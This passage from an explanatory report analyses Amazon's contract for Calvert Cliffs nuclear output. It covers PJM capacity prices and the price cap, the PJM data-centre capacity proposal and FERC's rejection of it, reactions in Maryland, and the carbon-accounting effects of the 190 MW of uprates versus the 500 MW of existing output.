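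In the capacity market, PJM buys enough capacity to cover its forecast of peak demand plus a reserve, so a data centre in that forecast can raise prices before it opens, or even if its developer never builds it. PJM buys roughly 135,000 MW in total, so an increase of $10 per megawatt-day adds about $490 million a year to customers' costs.

St. John reports in *PJM's big new data center plan* that the latest capacity auction, in June 2026, cost $16.4 billion. That matched the record set in December 2025 and was about eight times the cost a few years earlier. Even at these prices, PJM fell 6.6 GW short of its reliability requirement in December, according to a FERC order (2026), and 6.8 GW short in June. The Calvert Cliffs uprates would fill less than 3% of the June shortfall.

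Prices would have risen further without a cap. PJM introduced a temporary price cap and floor, originally about $325 and $175 per megawatt-day. In a January letter about data-centre growth, the board of PJM (2026) asked for views on keeping these limits for the two auctions covering June 2028 to May 2030, and in April 2026 FERC let PJM extend them. PJM argued that prices within this range would protect customers while still encouraging existing plants to stay open, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

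While the capacity price is at the cap, another 500 MW of demand can't raise it. The extra demand instead worsens the shortfall and increases the risk that PJM will have to cut customers off in an emergency. Calvert Cliffs' new capacity is due to start arriving in 2030, just as the extended cap runs out. If PJM doesn't extend the cap again, both Amazon's demand and the plant's new output could affect capacity prices.

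Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributed about $6.5 billion of the December auction's cost, or 40%, to data centres. Over that auction and the previous two, it attributed $23.1 billion to them, nearly half the total. It compared the auctions' actual costs with what they would have been without data-centre demand. The price cap lowers these estimates because it limits the actual cost but does not affect a comparison case in which prices are already below it.

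Amazon pays its own share of capacity costs, directly or through its retail supplier. That share would be about $80 million a year for 690 MW of peak demand at the December price. But this payment doesn't compensate other customers if Amazon's demand raises the price they pay.

### The dispute over existing nuclear power

Constellation argues that Amazon's money makes a larger and longer-lived plant possible. Constellation (2026) said the agreement would support "continued investment in and expansion of" Calvert Cliffs. In August, Dominguez called existing plants the "bedrock" of supply for data centres (Howland, 2026, *Existing power plants are ‘bedrock’ in supplying data centers*). An existing reactor can supply a customer years before a developer could finish a new one.

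That is an advantage for Amazon, but it doesn't help the region meet higher demand. PJM's board drew the same distinction in a January 2026 plan. *US Power-Grid Plan Aims to Accelerate Data-Center Connections* (Malik, 2026) says the plan was meant to make data centres "secure new capacity, rather than direct existing generation away from the grid".

The contract is for front-of-the-meter supply, so Constellation can respond that it isn't diverting power from the grid. This addresses the main objection to behind-the-meter contracts, but not the complaint about a lack of new capacity, because the plant would have sent its existing output to the same grid without Amazon.

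The data-centre industry has endorsed matching new demand with new generation, which only part of the contract does. In March 2026 the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, asked PJM to create a way for companies to do this. The coalition's *Draft Issue Charge* (2026) lists Amazon Data Services, Google and Meta among the co-sponsors. In a companion paper, the Data Center Coalition (2026) cited the principle that new demand "should not shift costs or reliability risks onto existing customers". Large technology companies have also signed a "ratepayer protection pledge" to build, bring or buy the new generation they need. If Amazon used the whole contract to serve new data centres, only 190 of the 690 MW would be new generation, from uprates.

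In a November 2025 complaint to FERC, the market monitor argued for a stricter rule that would let PJM make large customers wait until there was enough capacity and transmission to serve them. RTO Insider reported that FERC denied the complaint. The rule would have protected other customers more reliably than a power contract does, but it would also have delayed data centres that the grid could serve in all but a few hours of the year.

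Critics also object to one company claiming clean power that a whole region has relied on for decades. The sale leaves buyers such as hospitals and city governments with fewer contracts for emissions-free power to choose from, though it doesn't make anyone else's electricity dirtier. Amazon will have a predictable price for output that other buyers might have wanted. Constellation will still have most of the plant's output to sell, but smaller buyers may struggle to match what a technology company can offer.

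Amazon's purchase brings in private money and reduces the need for a state subsidy like the one Illinois gave the Clinton plant. Constellation may still use a federal loan, and customers across PJM will help pay for the plant through the market price of the output Amazon doesn't buy, but they will not pay a special charge on their bills for the uprates.

### Reactions in Maryland

Public debate in Maryland in 2026 was mostly about where to put data centres and who should pay for their power. Amazon dropped its planned three-data-centre campus at the nuclear plant in Calvert County after months of opposition from residents, according to WCBM's *Amazon abandons Calvert County data centers after community pushes back* (2026).

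The power contract supports the plant's jobs and tax payments, so the county gets some of the benefits promised for the campus without having the data centres next door. But if Amazon builds the same capacity elsewhere in PJM, such as in Virginia or Pennsylvania, Maryland isn't fully protected from the effect on prices, because Marylanders still buy from the same regional markets.

In September, environmental groups urged Maryland's government to slow the growth of data centres and create a statewide policy, while several local governments were imposing moratoriums, according to *Maryland Under Pressure as Local Moratoriums Supercharge Opposition to Data Centers* (Azhar, 2026). Governor Wes Moore was then less than two months from an election.

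Moore had already joined other governors in calling for technology companies to pay more of the cost. In January the White House and 13 governors proposed an emergency auction that would have forced the companies to bid for power supplies. Amazon's contract partly serves that aim by giving Constellation a long-term customer for new capacity, but Amazon can choose how much of its demand to cover.

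Maryland's Office of People's Counsel, which represents residential utility customers, focused on a separate PJM plan, the reliability backstop, to buy new capacity under long-term contracts and fill the gap left by its ordinary auctions. The office warned that this could expose customers to as much as $562 million in long-term costs (Azhar, 2026, *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). It worried that households would be committed to paying for power plants even if the expected data centres never opened.

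PJM said the success of its backstop auction plan depended on states protecting their retail customers (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). FERC approved only part of the plan in September because of concerns about how PJM would divide the costs. PJM then postponed the auction, which it had planned to open on 30 September, the day of the Amazon announcement (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*).

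By November, the office's doubts about the forecasts had proved partly right. Utilities had lowered their estimates of demand from large customers, and analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink from 6,800 MW to as little as 630 MW, according to *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026). If costs fell in proportion, the office's $562 million would become about $52 million. The Amazon contract doesn't create this kind of obligation for Maryland households. If Amazon needs less power than it expected, it bears the loss on its purchase.

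### The "Bring Your Own Power" proposal

In the summer of 2026 PJM proposed Bring Your Own New Capacity, a way to encourage data centres to pay for new supply. It was voluntary, although news reports described it as a rule that data centres should "bring their own power". A data centre could connect without new capacity, but PJM would count it among the first customers to cut their use when supplies ran short.

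PJM's *CIFP Framework for Service During Periods of Insufficient Resource Adequacy* (2026) describes rules that would have applied to demand of at least 50 MW at a single site that was not in service by 1 June 2027. In an emergency, PJM would have told the local utilities how much demand to cut, and they would have had 10 minutes to do it. A data centre could have kept running on its backup generators. It would have received a credit for the reduction, paid for by the customers it helped to protect.

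A company could have contracted for new capacity elsewhere on PJM's system, even in another state, and PJM would have accepted a power purchase agreement as evidence, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*.

The 190 MW of uprates would have qualified because PJM's list of eligible resources included uprates, though only the capacity they added. PJM credits a reactor with slightly less than its full output, but it also requires slightly less than one megawatt of credited capacity for each megawatt of peak demand. These adjustments roughly cancel, so the uprates would have covered about 190 MW of data-centre demand.

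The uprates would not have counted until they were running. A data centre that opened in 2028 relying on the Amazon contract could have faced cuts until at least 2030, and a delay to the uprates would have extended that risk. For 10 years, Constellation would also have had to accept whatever price the capacity auctions set for the new output, unless PJM went three years in a row without needing the special cuts. That would have cost Constellation little, because reactor owners usually accept the market price anyway.

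The 500 MW of existing output would not have counted, because it had already cleared in earlier capacity auctions. Amazon also could not have argued that its contract kept the plant open, because PJM expressly excluded delayed retirements. In November 2025, data-centre companies, governors and the utilities Exelon and PPL had earlier proposed recognising "prevention of resource retirement" if an independent audit confirmed it, according to the Data Center Coalition (2025). Amazon might have claimed some of its 500 MW under that rule, but only by showing that Calvert Cliffs would otherwise close.

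Under PJM's version, as in the worked example, 190 MW of the 690 MW of new data-centre demand would therefore have had matching capacity and 500 MW would not. PJM might have cut only part of the 500 MW. If 10,000 MW of new demand across the region had lacked its own capacity and PJM had been 6,800 MW short, at most 68% of that demand would have been subject to cuts. Amazon's share would have been at most about 340 MW if utilities had divided the cuts evenly.

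On 9 October 2026, FERC rejected most of PJM's large load interconnection plan, including the rules for new capacity and the special service for data centres without it. The commission found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). The commissioners wrote that federal law leaves retail electricity sales to the states (quoted in SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026). FERC kept two small parts of the plan (Marcellus Drilling News, *Strike Two*, 2026).

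PJM had tried to avoid this problem by letting utilities and states choose which customers to cut. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility regulator, had thought this might be PJM's only "defensible and sustainable way" to protect customers from higher bills, St. John reported, but FERC was not persuaded.

States can still write their own rules. In Virginia, Dominion has created a rate class for very large customers with minimum charges for generation and power lines, according to States Newsroom's *New proposal from grid operator PJM* (2026). In Illinois, the consumer group Citizens Utility Board supports a bill that would require data centres to pay for clean energy. Its campaign manager, Clara Summers, said in July that "no state that I know of yet is completely prepared" for the role PJM wanted states to play. Amazon's 500 MW could count as new supply in one state but not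 in another, depending on how each defines the term.

PJM is also changing how it reviews new power plants and large customers. Its fast track, which FERC approved in June 2026, accepts only resources of at least 250 MW that can be running within three years (Howland, 2026, *FERC approves PJM fast-track review for ‘shovel-ready’ power projects*), so the 190 MW Calvert Cliffs uprates are too small to qualify. In November PJM proposed studying large customers and generators together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). If FERC agrees, a company could learn sooner whether the grid can handle both its new demand and the new supply it has contracted for.

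### Carbon dioxide

Amazon's reported emissions and the grid's actual emissions can move in opposite directions. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the standard most large companies use, a company calculates its emissions from electricity in two ways. One uses the average emissions of the grids that supply it. The other uses its contracts, so a company that buys emissions-free power and its environmental attributes can report zero emissions for that amount of electricity.

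If Amazon has bought the attributes, it can count about 5.7 million MWh a year as emissions-free in its contract-based figure. PJM's published average emission rate has recently been around 750 pounds of carbon dioxide per MWh. At that rate, the purchase would lower Amazon's reported emissions by about 2 million tonnes a year. About 1.4 million tonnes of this comes from the 500 MW of existing output. Selling that output to Amazon transfers the right to claim it but doesn't change how much fuel any power plant burns.

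The 190 MW of new capacity does change it. When a reactor produces more, PJM needs less from the plants that adjust their output to meet demand, which are mostly gas and some coal. PJM publishes separate rates for these plants, and they are higher than the average, at roughly 1,000 pounds per MWh. The uprates would produce about 1.58 million MWh a year, so

1.58 million MWh × 1,000 pounds ÷ 2,205 pounds per tonne ≈ 0.7 million tonnes a year.

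The system average instead gives about 0.5 million tonnes, but it is less appropriate because it includes nuclear and wind output that would barely change. The higher estimate roughly equals the annual emissions of 150,000 cars.

The uprates avoid this amount compared with running the same grid without them. Whether emissions rise or fall because of the whole contract depends on the same assumptions as the effect on supply. At 1,000 pounds per MWh, the annual changes are:

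| | Plant would have kept running | Plant would have closed, after August 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract brings 690 MW of new demand | 2.0 million tonnes more | 4.7 million tonnes less |
| The demand would have come anyway | 0.7 million tonnes less | 7.5 million tonnes less |

In the top-left case, Amazon could report zero emissions for nearly all the electricity its new data centres use while power plants in PJM emit an extra 2.0 million tonnes a year. Its accounts would follow the rules, but they would be a poor measure of how much building the data centres had changed emissions.

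The emissions figures for closure are probably too high because they rely on today's emission rates, which describe the effect of small changes in demand or supply on the existing grid. If Calvert Cliffs closed, investors would have years of warning and would build some replacements, perhaps solar farms and batteries as well as gas plants. The estimate for the uprates is more reliable because 190 MW is a small change, but it too will shrink if PJM's other plants become cleaner during the 2030s.

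Data centres' backup generators, most of which burn diesel, can also add to local air pollution. The Piedmont Environmental Council and the Sierra Club asked Virginia's governor to require public notice when these generators run, States Newsroom reported. The groups cited four federal emergency orders, covering 21 days between January and July 2026, that allowed generators to exceed their usual emissions limits if PJM needed them.

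If 500 MW of data centres switched to diesel for 20 hours a year, they would emit about 7,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a tiny amount compared with the other figures. The main harm would come from soot and nitrogen oxides, which nearby residents would breathe on some of the hottest days of the year.
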